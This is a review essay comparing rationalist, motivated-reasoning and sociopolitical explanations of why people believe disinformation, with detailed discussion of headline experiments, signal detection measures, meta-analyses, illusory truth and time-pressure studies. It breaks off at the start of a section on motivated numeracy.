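# Why People Adopt Disinformation: Rationalist and Sociopolitical Accounts and What They Imply for Research and Intervention

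## The two accounts and what they disagree about

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread on purpose for political or economic gain. Governments, parties and companies have long used it, but academic interest grew quickly after 2016, when a US presidential election and the British vote to leave the European Union drew attention to invented news stories on social media. Psychologists, political scientists, media scholars and computer scientists have since tried to explain why people believe such content, but they disagree. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019), in *Why Do People Fall for Fake News?*, argue that people often just don't think critically enough about what they read. Other researchers trace belief to ideology, emotion, trust, social position and group identity. A reminder to think should help if people believe disinformation because they don't think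 enough, but it may do very little if they reason well enough from a distorted picture of society.

### Terms

Misinformation is the broader term, covering false or misleading content regardless of intent, though some writers reserve it for falsehoods that people pass on innocently. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, define it by content alone. This suits the experiments better because a participant looking at a headline usually cannot know why somebody wrote it. Fake news is a narrower term for fabricated stories that are formatted as news reports but produced without a newsroom's procedures or aims. Ross and colleagues also study hyperpartisan news, which is slanted coverage of real events. According to one of their headlines, Donald Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox and prosecutors had used them against him within two hours. Trump had in fact made an admission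 about his former lawyer, but a reader could not tell from the headline what it was.

Believing a claim, sharing it and acting on it are separate events. In a 2021 review, *The Psychology of Fake News*, Pennycook and Rand report a large gap between what people believe and what they share, which they attribute mostly to inattention. Judging a headline's accuracy makes people less willing to share false headlines afterwards, so Ross and colleagues asked some participants only about accuracy and others only about sharing. Researchers know least about action, and in *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand called tests of how fake news affects later beliefs and behaviour "sorely needed".

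*Beyond Belief* (Harris, 2023) argues that disinformation need not aim to make people believe something false, as most definitions assume, partly because some of it serves only to keep people from the truth. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 came down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Kremlin-affiliated outlets published incompatible stories, including that Ukrainian jets had attacked the plane on American instructions and that NATO had been trying to hit Vladimir Putin's private jet. The stories only had to confuse people, since nobody who wanted the public to settle on one of them would have published both.

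Harris also argues that content can change behaviour without changing belief. Some visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, say it is safe but still cannot step onto it. Similarly, a video of someone shaking uncontrollably after a vaccination may make viewers reluctant to get the vaccine, even if they don't think the video gives them a good reason to avoid it. Repeating accurate crime statistics often enough may lead listeners to associate immigrants with crime. Harris therefore defines disinformation by the intent to manipulate behaviour through beliefs or belief-like states, and does not require the content to be false.

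The point about confusion seems right, because the Flight 17 case is hard to describe any other way. The point about associations is weaker. Harris concedes that there is little evidence that disinformation works this way, and leaves open what would make an association, as opposed to a belief, mistaken. The point is still a problem for the experiments, most of which measure how accurate people think a headline is, because someone could judge the headline correctly and still form the association.

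### Classical reasoning

Pennycook and Rand call their position the classical reasoning account. It grows out of dual-process theory, the idea that the mind has fast, intuitive processes and slow, deliberate ones that can catch the fast ones' errors. They illustrate it with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The intuitive answer is ten cents, which 65% of participants gave in one of Pennycook's earlier studies. But then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself, so the correct answer is five cents. Puzzles like this make up the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first intuitive answer.

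Applied to news, the argument is roughly that people avoid effortful thinking when they can, especially when they are skimming a feed. False headlines often appeal to intuition because they stir emotion, provoke outrage, or look familiar from an earlier encounter. Readers who stop to ask whether a story is plausible will usually notice the problem, so people who reflect more should be better at telling true stories from false ones, whichever party a story favors. Relevant knowledge should also help, since it gives reflective readers something to check the story against. Pennycook and Rand concluded from their studies that "people fall for fake news because they fail to think".

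Pennycook and Rand are less sweeping than that sentence suggests. In their newspaper essay, they grant that both camps seem partly right, and they accept that reasoning can make partisans' judgment worse, though they treat such cases as exceptions. Their own data also show a partisan gap, with Clinton supporters rating pro-Democratic fake news as more accurate than pro-Republican fake news, and Trump supporters doing the reverse. They suggest that the two sides may simply have different prior beliefs about what is plausible.

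That is close to what their critics say. The two sides still disagree about how thinking affects those prior beliefs. Pennycook and Rand expect thinking to override them, at least with stories as implausible as most fake news, whereas a sociopolitical theorist would expect people to use those beliefs in their thinking.

### The sociopolitical account, layer by layer

The label "rationalist" comes largely from critics of the account. In *What is the disinformation problem?*, Rabb (2023) applies it to what he calls the dominant paradigm of disinformation research, which he contrasts with a "sociopolitical" paradigm. He assembled the dominant view from academic papers, journalism, films, and statements by companies and governments, and sorted it into four layers: the content of disinformation, the individuals who believe it, the groups they belong to, and the institutions that produce or carry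 it.

The result is a composite, and no single researcher necessarily holds all of it. Pennycook and Rand's theory belongs almost entirely to the individual layer. *Lazy, not biased* presents their theory as a challenger rather than the dominant view, and describes partisanship as perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of belief in political fake news, popular with experts and the press. Rabb also says he is concerned with disinformation rather than misinformation or fake news, but many of the experiments he criticises used fake headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked. A finding about odd headlines from unknown websites could be sound and still have little bearing on how a government wins support for a war.

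Rabb describes the dominant concern about content as separating true statements from false ones, either by hand through fact-checking or in bulk with machine-learning classifiers. He objects that a lot of harmful material would pass. For example, the sentence "Muslims are among us", which he takes from the philosopher Jason Stanley, is true, but a speaker uses it to make people afraid. In 2022 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson argued that employees with children raise a company's healthcare costs, and that companies therefore encourage abortion to save money. The conclusion does not follow, though the premise may well be true. Rabb would look instead at the ideology a message draws on, the groups it sets against each other, and its trust cues, which are signs in or around the message of who is behind it and whether they should be believed.

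His objection has some support. A feature from the Pulitzer Center reports that the most-read vaccine articles on Facebook in early 2021 included stories from reputable outlets with misleading headlines. Far more people saw those stories than saw all the vaccine content flagged as misinformation. In the same feature, the researcher Kate Starbird complains that current definitions treat misinformation as single items, such as an article or a tweet, although campaigns often work by selective amplification. But the objection does not apply to all researchers. Ross and colleagues added hyperpartisan headlines to their materials partly because outright fakes had proved rarer than people thought.

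The two accounts disagree mainly about whether people who adopt disinformation are reasoning badly. In Rabb's reading, the experimental literature treats them as defective thinkers who score low on reflection tests, and whom researchers call lazy and hope to nudge towards the truth. His alternative starts from a person's worldview, their wider set of beliefs about how society works. Nobody has time to verify more than a small part of what they believe, so everyone relies on trusted authorities and on what they already hold, and a claim that looks absurd in one worldview can look reasonable in another. Beliefs also meet emotional and social needs, since denying climate change may ease a fear of death and agreeing with friends helps to keep those friendships. Rabb concludes that the disinformed are "operating rationally within flawed or manipulated worldviews".

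Rabb defends the believer's rationality, and Pennycook and Rand also argue that people are less irrational than the partisan-bias camp claims, so neither account dismisses people as irrational. But Rabb doubts that more thinking would be enough. He points to QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers believe a secret cabal of child abusers is behind US politics. They question what they hear and do their own political research, and Rabb calls them "not lazy in the slightest". I think most psychologists would reply that the example is weaker than it looks, because a person can read for hours without once doubting their first hunch, and cognitive reflection refers to that doubting. The example at least suggests that people can put in a lot of effort and still be wrong.

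Rabb's complaint that the dominant view leaves out emotion is not quite fair either. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) ran a series of studies on it in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*. But they treat emotion mainly as a source of bad gut judgments, whereas Rabb treats it as an ordinary part of how anyone forms political beliefs.

The dominant account of how groups matter is about echo chambers. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT imagined a personalised newspaper, the "Daily Me", in 1995, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2001 that online communities of interest would polarise their members. Rabb answers that most people do come across opposing arguments but disregard them, and he attributes this to group membership. Groups form around shared worldviews, and a member who drops the worldview risks losing status or the group itself. Once people firmly divide themselves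 into "us" and "them", they stop considering the other side's claims fairly, including the correct ones.

The classical reasoning studies offer little evidence against this, because their participants read a list of headlines alone. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that their mix of stories for and against a participant's politics does not resemble a real Facebook feed. They also assume that echo chambers exist, which Rabb disputes.

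Rabb says people usually blame disinformation on Russian operatives, bots, the Macedonian teenagers who earned advertising money from invented stories in 2016, and the social media companies that carried them. He thinks this excuses institutions that are more to blame. The US government sold the Iraq War on false pretences, fossil fuel companies denied global warming they knew about, and news organisations have commercial and political reasons for what they report. He relies heavily on Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, whose study of the 2016 election found that bots and Russian operations mattered little compared with mainstream media. *From Panic to Policy*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, similarly warns that the emphasis on foreign online manipulation may be misplaced. Timcke (2025), in *Fighting Disinformation Demands Confronting Social and Economic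 Drivers*, also criticises the authorities for remedies that focus on platforms and ignore market structures and material conditions.

The two accounts conflict least at this layer. One can accept that governments and companies are the main producers of disinformation and still think people would resist it better if they reflected more. Rabb includes institutions in his explanation of belief because he thinks they build the worldviews they later exploit. In his example, rising inequality makes struggling people fear further loss. A campaign offers them a scapegoat, its racist or xenophobic message becomes part of how they see the world, and they are then readier to believe the next campaign.

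Rabb offers little new evidence for this chain. His paper is a theoretical review limited to the United States. He posted a single preprint version in December 2023, and there seems to be no journal version or published reply. The argument also risks being circular. If the only evidence of someone's worldview is the claims they accept, then saying "they believed it because it fits their worldview" explains nothing. The account needs a measure of worldview that does not depend on the belief in question. Rabb proposes such measures but does not supply one.

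The general position does not depend on him, though. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024) calls for research on the sociopolitical conditions that shape how people interpret information. In Noema's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (2025), scholars at New York University argue that their field has overstated the role of online misinformation in politics. The restriction to one country is a more lasting concern for both sides, since the experiments above also used American participants. Farooq and de Vreese (2026), in *Disinformation and its Sociopolitical Context*, stress that the causes, actors and effects of disinformation vary with social, cultural and political context.

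### Motivated reasoning

A third position, motivated reasoning, lies between these two and predates both papers. In motivated reasoning, people are guided by a wish to reach a certain conclusion and not only by a wish to be accurate. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) focuses on the wish to keep one's place in a group.

Kahan argues that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, because her vote and her purchases are too small to alter the risk to herself or to anyone she cares about. Her opinion may have a large effect on her social life, however, if views on climate have come to signal political loyalty, because the people around her may take the wrong view as a sign that she is stupid or untrustworthy. It is therefore in her interest to believe what her group believes, even if the group is wrong about the science.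 Kahan calls the benefit of doing so "expressive utility", and supposes that people pursue it without being aware of it.

If fitting one's beliefs to the group is a task like any other, careful thinkers should be better at it. They can find the flaw in an unwelcome study and work out which side of a technical dispute their party takes. More reflection should then push partisans further apart. In a sample of 1,750 US adults, Kahan found that the highest scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test were the most likely to judge evidence along ideological lines, and that conservatives were no more prone to this than liberals. Pennycook and Rand, however, found that more reflective participants were more sceptical of fake-news headlines, even when a story suited their own side.

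Kahan and Rabb both stress group identity, and Rabb includes motivated reasoning in his account. But they disagree about where the error occurs. Rabb places it mainly in the premises, so a fair-minded person with the same worldview and trusted sources could reach the same false conclusion. Kahan argues that people may start from sound premises and still weigh the evidence with a bias towards their group's answer. These explanations are hard to distinguish by experiment because a Republican who doubts a story about Republican corruption might be protecting her party, or might have reasons that seem good to her for thinking it unlikely.

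The accounts therefore lead to different remedies. Pennycook and Rand want resources devoted to accurate information and to training people to think more critically. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, argues that correct information is not enough and that communicators must also keep questions of fact from becoming signs of group membership. Rabb favours campaigns that appeal to the believer's worldview and gradually correct it. He proposed a research programme rather than a list of hypotheses, so some of the predictions under his name below are inferences from his position. In the table, a congenial claim is one that favours the group or views of the person judging it.

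| | Classical reasoning (Pennycook and Rand) | Motivated reasoning (Kahan) | Sociopolitical account (Rabb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who believes | People of any party who reflect little or lack relevant knowledge | People with strong group commitments, above all the most reflective of them | People whose worldview, social position and trusted sources fit the message, however hard they think |
| Which falsehoods | Those with intuitive appeal, such as emotional or familiar stories, whether congenial or not | Congenial claims on issues that have come to mark group loyalty | Claims that match an ideology, carry the right trust cues or blame a distrusted group |
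| What would change their minds | Stopping to think, better information, training in critical thinking | Separating the fact from group identity; correct information alone falls short | Messages that start from the believer's worldview and shift it gradually; in the long run, changes in the institutions that shape it |

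## How belief in false content is measured

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from experiments in which people read headlines and say whether they believe them. Researchers can score the answers in several ways, and part of the disagreement between the two accounts comes from the choice of scoring method.

### The headline task

A typical version appears in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020). Participants saw 15 true and 15 false headlines about the pandemic, formatted as Facebook posts with a picture and an opening sentence. One group said whether each claim was accurate, and another said whether they would consider sharing the story. Fact-checking sites, health experts or science websites had identified the false headlines as false, and the true ones came from mainstream news media.

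Political studies also vary which side a headline favours. *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023) used 60 headlines, half true and half false, and a pilot study confirmed that half of each set favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Every participant therefore judged both true and false headlines favouring their own side and the other side. The headlines were shown without sources. Most earlier studies had labelled false items with the names of dubious websites and true items with the names of mainstream outlets, so participants could have appeared good at judging claims just by recognising the outlet.

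Methods for measuring belief in false content vary a lot. Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2026), in *The news we use*, reviewed 881 psychological studies that used fake news. The median study showed six false items and three true ones, and about 70% of studies mentioned no pilot test of their materials. In 320 studies participants saw only false items, though in 97 of these a separate group saw true ones. Leaving out true headlines is a serious limitation because, if people reject more false ones after a training session, researchers can't tell whether they have become better judges or started to doubt everything.

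### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a mathematical way of separating those two possibilities. It applies to any task with two kinds of item and two possible answers. When people judge headlines as true or false, the hit rate, H, is the share of true headlines a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false headlines they call true.

The theory assumes that each headline seems more or less convincing to the reader, who answers "true" whenever it passes their acceptance threshold. How convincing headlines seem varies along a bell curve, and the curve for true headlines normally sits higher than the curve for false ones. Two numbers then describe the person's answers:

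d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The first number, d′, measures truth discernment as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Someone who is guessing has a d′ of zero. The second, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for people who accept claims readily and positive for people who are hard to convince. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, so Gawronski and colleagues replaced 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines of that kind.

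Suppose a partisan judges 40 headlines, ten of each type.

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 | −0.5 × (0.84 + 0) = −0.42 | 13 of 20 |
| Uncongenial | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 | −0.5 × (0 − 0.84) = +0.42 | 13 of 20 |

This person tells true from false equally well for congenial and uncongenial claims, but accepts five congenial falsehoods and only two uncongenial ones. They also reject five uncongenial truths and only two congenial ones. Their partisan bias is the difference between the two thresholds, 0.84.

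The accuracy score is 65% in both rows, so it doesn't reveal the bias. Neither does the difference score that many studies use (the share of true headlines accepted minus the share of false ones accepted), which is 30 points in both. A researcher who had shown only false headlines would have seen acceptance rates of 50% and 20%, and might have concluded that partisans lose their ability to tell true from false when a story suits them.

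Another weakness of the difference score is that the same gap can correspond to quite different levels of discernment. Accepting 95% of true headlines and 65% of false ones gives a d′ of 1.26, while accepting 65% and 35% gives 0.77, although the gap is 30 points in both cases.

These choices affect which remedies seem to work. Bad News is an online game meant to help players recognise misinformation. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, a reanalysis of the available experiments found that, in all but two cases, players became more inclined to answer "false" but no better at telling false headlines from true ones.

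### One dataset, two readings

Pennycook and Rand reasoned that if partisanship corrupts judgment, people should show less discernment between true and false stories when the stories flatter their side. They did not find this, and concluded that people are lazy rather than biased. Gawronski and colleagues define partisan bias differently, as a lower threshold for accepting claims that favor one's own side. People can have this bias even when their discernment is equal for both sides' claims, as in the table above.

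Batailler and colleagues (2022) applied signal detection theory to Pennycook and Rand's data. More reflective participants had higher discernment, meaning they were better at telling true news from false, as the classical reasoning account predicts. Participants also had a much lower threshold for accepting congenial news, as motivational accounts predict. The two camps had been treating discernment and acceptance threshold as answers to the same question, although they are different measures.

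Gawronski and colleagues found the same pattern in their own first experiment, with 373 Americans. Whether a headline was congenial had no detectable effect on d′ but a very large effect on c. The bias appeared both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share, although those deciding what to share gave much less weight to whether a headline was true.

Discernment, threshold and bias each help to explain who accepts falsehoods. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave 274 Americans 80 political headlines and gave 222 people, most of them British, 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. The political group accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, and the vaccine group accepted 66% of the true statements and 24% of the false ones. The researchers then calculated the three quantities for each person from half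 the items and used them to predict which falsehoods the person accepted in the other half. All three made independent contributions in 23 of 24 tests. Cognitive reflection was associated with better discernment in both studies, but neither it nor any of the 14 other traits measured had a reliable link to the threshold or the bias.

Researchers can't use signal detection theory alone to tell why the threshold differs, though. Partisans may be protecting their side, or they may start from different prior beliefs, and Kahan and Rabb disagree about this. In the worked example, the answers would be exactly the same if the threshold stayed where it was and both curves moved up by 0.84 for congenial claims. The term "partisan bias" therefore describes a pattern in the answers, whatever its cause.

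### Two large meta-analyses

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effects from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. It included only studies that used real-world news, with a few exceptions, and only results from groups that had received no intervention. Despite this range of countries, most participants came from Europe (54%) or the United States (34%), with only 6% from Asia and 2% from Africa.

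People rated true news as more accurate than false news by an average of 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and 298 of the 303 effects were in that direction. In the studies with individual-level data, about 80% of participants rated true items higher than false ones on average. These results conflict with the popular fear that people can no longer tell true news from false, at least when they are asked to do so.

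Most of the studies reported only average ratings, so Pfänder and Altay could not calculate c for all of them. Instead they measured how far the ratings of true and false news were from the best possible rating for each, and subtracted the error for false news from the error for true news. They call a positive result a scepticism bias, meaning that people doubt true news more than they believe false news. In the worked example, the uncongenial row would score +30 points and the congenial row −30. Across all studies the bias was 0.32 standard deviations, so participants leaned slightly towards disbelief.

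Fourteen of the articles compared congenial with uncongenial political news. The scepticism bias was 0.78 higher for uncongenial news (0.58) than for congenial news (−0.20, not reliably different from zero). Discernment differed by only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they dislike, but not especially gullible about news they like.

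Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, analyzed a narrower set of studies in more detail. They fitted a single signal detection model to individual answers from 31 US studies, which included 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people. Participants answered correctly 68% of the time, with an average d′ of 1.19. The model also estimated how characteristics of people and headlines related to discernment and to the tendency to answer "true".

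| | Discernment | Tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cognitive reflection | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| More congenial headline | +0.10 (uncertain) | +0.29 |
| Reflection combined with congeniality | +0.04 (uncertain) | +0.16 |
| Republican instead of Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Older | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More educated | +0.07 (uncertain) | +0.10 |
| Familiar headline | +0.16 (uncertain) | +1.03 |

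For reflection, congeniality, age and education, each figure is the change over two standard deviations, roughly from a low value to a high one. "Uncertain" marks estimates that Sultan and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The familiarity figures come from a separate analysis of only six studies, in which participants said whether they recognised each headline.

These results can support both accounts. Cognitive reflection was most strongly related to discernment, whereas congeniality mainly affected people's readiness to say "true". Older people, despite their reputation for sharing false stories, were better judges than younger people. Education, somewhat surprisingly, made no clear difference to discernment.

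The third row bears on Kahan's claim that reflective people are the most partisan. The effect of congeniality on answers was indeed larger among more reflective participants. Sultan and colleagues advise caution, though, because the effect is small and two large studies with representative samples had not found it.

Even if the effect is real, the coefficients imply that more reflective people believe fewer congenial falsehoods, not more, and accept uncongenial truths at about the same rate as less reflective people. For an otherwise average participant and headline, someone one standard deviation below the mean in reflection would accept about 39% of congenial falsehoods, and someone one standard deviation above it about 23%. For uncongenial truths, the figures are about 64% and 66%. Sultan and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are a rough calculation from their published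 estimates.

Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis found an overall bias towards scepticism, whereas Sultan and colleagues' found that participants were about equally accurate on true and false headlines. The rating scale may partly explain this difference. Someone who rates every true headline "somewhat accurate" and every false one "not at all accurate" has made no mistakes, but Pfänder and Altay's measure counts them as sceptical because they didn't give true news the top rating. Sultan and colleagues reduced all ratings to "true" or "false", which removes such differences in confidence. Pfänder and Altay also found a smaller scepticism bias in studies with yes-or-no answers than in those with four-point scales.

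They agree about politics, however, and research on other material supports the same conclusion. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a registered report on statements by politicians, estimated that political agreement had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief and about 0.08 on discernment.

### What the task leaves out

The results depend on which headlines researchers choose. They usually take false headlines from fact-checkers and true ones from mainstream outlets, which probably makes the task easier than judging a random sample of news. Three of the articles in Pfänder and Altay's review collected new headlines automatically from news outlets and had people check them soon after publication. In these studies, discernment was lower and participants were too ready to believe headlines rather than too sceptical. The finding that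 people are slightly too sceptical may therefore hold only for the kind of false news that fact-checkers pick out.

Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, tested how much the choice of headlines mattered in Pennycook and Rand's second study, in which Clinton supporters told fake news from real news better than Trump supporters did. He drew 16 of the 24 headlines at random 500 times, keeping the balance of true and false and of pro-Clinton and pro-Trump items. Clinton supporters had a significant advantage in only 49.2% of the draws. Some of that instability would appear with any headlines, because shorter tests give noisier scores. Still, a party difference that depends so much on which eight headlines are left out is not a firm basis for claims about conservatives and liberals.

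In his own study he drew 80 items at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites, and 1,393 Americans each rated eight of them. Conservatives were worse at telling true from false, while liberals were more influenced by whether an item suited their politics. Both differences tended to disappear when he rebalanced the items so that equal numbers favoured each side. The false items in his sample leaned conservative, as other researchers have found for false news in general. Balancing the headlines makes it fairer to compare how people reason, but an unbalanced set better shows how often each side is fooled in practice. The party effect in Sultan and colleagues' table could come from differences between the people or from the choice of headlines.

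Error rates also depend on the mix of true and false headlines. Experiments usually show equal numbers, but most news that people encounter is true. If the partisan in the worked example read 90 true stories and 10 false ones, the congenial threshold would produce 23 errors and the uncongenial one 47, although both gave 35% errors in the balanced test. Too much doubt causes more errors when most of the news is true. The mix may also affect how well people judge headlines. Webster and colleagues describe an experiment by Orchinik and colleagues in which participants saw either 80% true or 80% false headlines, and were worse at detecting whichever type was rarer.

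True but misleading content is even harder to fit into the task. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes one of the most widely shared stories on Facebook in early 2021, a *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically not false, but it implied that the vaccine had killed him. A participant who called it accurate and then decided against vaccination would have scored a hit. Rabb's objection that true statements can serve as propaganda therefore applies to the measure, and adjusting d′ or c would not fix the problem. The labels can also be doubtful. The researchers behind the COVID-19 study above realised afterwards that one of their false headlines, about bats as the source of the virus, was more misleading or unverified than untrue.

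Participants usually see each headline once, while a successful falsehood may appear in someone's feed many times. This repetition could matter a great deal, since Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to call a headline true if they recognised it. But recognition was self-reported, and the analysis left out experiments that controlled earlier exposure. People may also be more likely to have already seen stories that suit their politics, so part of the apparent partisan bias could be due to familiarity.

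Social media users rarely stop to rate the accuracy of posts. Being asked to do so in a study may make people more careful than usual, which would inflate measured discernment. But Pfänder and Altay point out that people may protect themselves by avoiding sources they distrust, which they cannot do when researchers choose the headlines.

When a study shows the outlet's name, researchers can't easily tell whether participants are judging the claim or the outlet. But removing the name takes away one of the trust cues that sociopolitical theorists think people rely on most. Sultan and colleagues found better discernment in studies that displayed sources, while Pfänder and Altay found no reliable difference. Both compared separate studies, which could have differed in other ways too.

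Plain headlines also don't show which friend posted the story, the comments beneath it or how many people liked it. Webster and colleagues cite a study by Lawson and colleagues in which people shared news more often when one of their online contacts had shared it. That result is about sharing, not belief, but people paid a small amount to read isolated headlines have little reason to worry about what their friends will think.

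## Deliberation, knowledge and familiarity

According to the classical reasoning account, a false headline first gives readers a misleading impression, perhaps because it looks familiar. Readers then fail to correct that impression because they don't think enough or lack the relevant knowledge. Psychologists have run many experiments on familiarity and several on thinking time, but they know much less about the role of knowledge.

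### Why repeated claims seem true

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants see a list of statements that few people could confirm or reject, and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature, they still found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, and by about as much for false statements as for true ones. A single earlier exposure is enough to produce the effect, according to *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* (2024).

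The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable because, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) points out, a coherent argument is also easier to follow than an incoherent one. People go wrong when the ease comes only from having seen the words before. Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement seem more coherent.

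The effect of repetition is weaker for news than for trivia. Ye and colleagues estimate it at 0.17 standard deviations for headlines and 0.41 for ordinary statements, perhaps because researchers choose trivia for its ambiguity but don't always choose headlines that way. The effect also depends on what people do when they first see the claim. It was 0.47 when participants had read the statement passively, but only 0.10, not reliably different from zero, when they had judged whether it was true. Someone scrolling through a feed is probably closer to the passive readers. The benefit of an early judgment also seems to wear off after about two days.

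Knowledge does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which repetition raised belief in statements that contradicted what participants already knew, and others in which the effect lasted a month. They also cite evidence that repetition works on highly implausible claims, though Ye and colleagues describe the results for extremely implausible ones as inconsistent. People with greater cognitive ability are not noticeably less susceptible, and paying participants for correct answers does not remove the effect. Familiarity therefore fits the first half of the classical account, that first impressions mislead, better than the second, that thought and knowledge correct them. The effect is small, however, and a person can find a repeated claim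 slightly more credible and still reject it.

### Do reflective people judge better?

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand tested whether reflection serves partisanship. In January 2017, 802 American online workers rated the accuracy of 30 headlines and solved seven reflection puzzles. Another 2,644 did much the same with 24 headlines that summer. More reflective Clinton supporters believed pro-Democratic fake headlines less than other Clinton supporters did, the opposite of what we would expect if reflection served partisanship. The correlations between reflection and belief were −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. For Trump supporters and pro-Republican fake headlines, they were −0.08 and −0.14, although the first was too weak to distinguish from zero.

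More reflective participants were also better at telling real news from fake. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, so reflection scores accounted for at most about 8% of the differences between people in this ability. In the first study, the link remained when Pennycook and Rand left out headlines that participants had already seen, so the more reflective participants were not simply better informed about the particular stories. Education, a crude stand-in for general knowledge, was less strongly linked to this ability than reflection was.

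Partisans may have more room to rationalise a slanted account of a real event than a fake news story that is obviously invented. Ross and colleagues therefore asked participants whether hyperpartisan headlines described real events "in an accurate and unbiased way". More reflective participants were no more likely than less reflective ones to say yes when the slant favoured their side. They were better at distinguishing true headlines from hyperpartisan ones in most comparisons, and worse in none.

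### Judging fast and judging slowly

Reflective people may differ in many ways, so these correlations cannot show that thinking itself improves judgment. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) varied how much opportunity people had to think. Most of their 1,012 participants judged each of 16 political headlines twice. They first had seven seconds to answer, roughly the time it takes to read a headline, while keeping a pattern of five dots in memory. They then saw the headline again, with no time limit and nothing to memorise. A comparison group answered once, without any constraint.

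In their second answers, participants were less likely to believe false headlines from either side, while their belief in true ones hardly changed. This happened even though they were seeing each headline for the second time, which should if anything have made it more believable. If people think in order to defend their party, they should instead have believed congenial headlines more and uncongenial ones less, regardless of truth. Participants did believe congenial headlines more than uncongenial ones, but by about the same amount in both answers. The estimated change in that gap was 0.004 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.17), on a scale where discernment improved by 0.36.

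Participants who had to hurry believed more false headlines than the comparison group, who answered only once and could take their time. They also believed fewer true headlines that were bad for their own side. Time to think therefore made people more willing to accept unwelcome news when it was true, which is the opposite of what Kahan's theory predicts. But first impressions sometimes persisted. On headlines that were bad for their side, people who had already given a hurried answer made more mistakes in their final answers than the comparison group did.

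In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) removed the memory task and varied only the time limit. They showed 32 headlines to 760 American Democrats and Republicans, paid them five pence for each correct answer, and gave half of them only six seconds to respond. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. Hurried participants did worse on both true and false headlines, but they were no more inclined to answer "true" overall, and their preference for headlines that suited their politics did not change.

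Three percentage points is a small loss. The time limit was also mild, since people in a pilot study typically took only 6.9 seconds with no limit. The experiment may therefore understate the harm done by a quick glance at a feed. It may equally show that most people don't deliberate much about headlines even when they have time and are paid to get them right.

In both experiments, people with high reflection scores also kept an advantage when they were hurried. This is hard for the classical account to explain, because if they do better by stopping to think, time pressure should remove their advantage. Bago and colleagues found a smaller advantage in the hurried answers, while in the 2022 experiment time pressure made no detectable difference. Some of what the reflection test measures must already affect the first impression, whether that is knowledge, general ability or a habit of doubt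 that no longer takes effort. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge the criticism that the test partly measures skill with numbers. They reply that in other research it predicts things such as religious belief even after accounting for ability, but they leave the question open for news.

Familiarity is also a problem for the account. In the time-pressure experiment, participants were far more likely to call a headline true if they recognised it, and hurrying them slightly weakened this tendency. If familiarity misleads people mainly when they don't think, hurrying them should have strengthened it. The association was also much larger than the effect researchers get by repeating headlines. The scales are not quite the same, but the gap suggests that recognising a headline reflects more than repetition. People may recognise a story because a source they trust reported it, or may think they have heard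 it because it sounds right.

### Motivated numeracy

Researchers who think that reasoning ability deepens partisan error usually cite an experiment about numbers. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what they showed. For some participants the study tested a skin cream. For others it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The gun-control version looked like this, with figures from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024):

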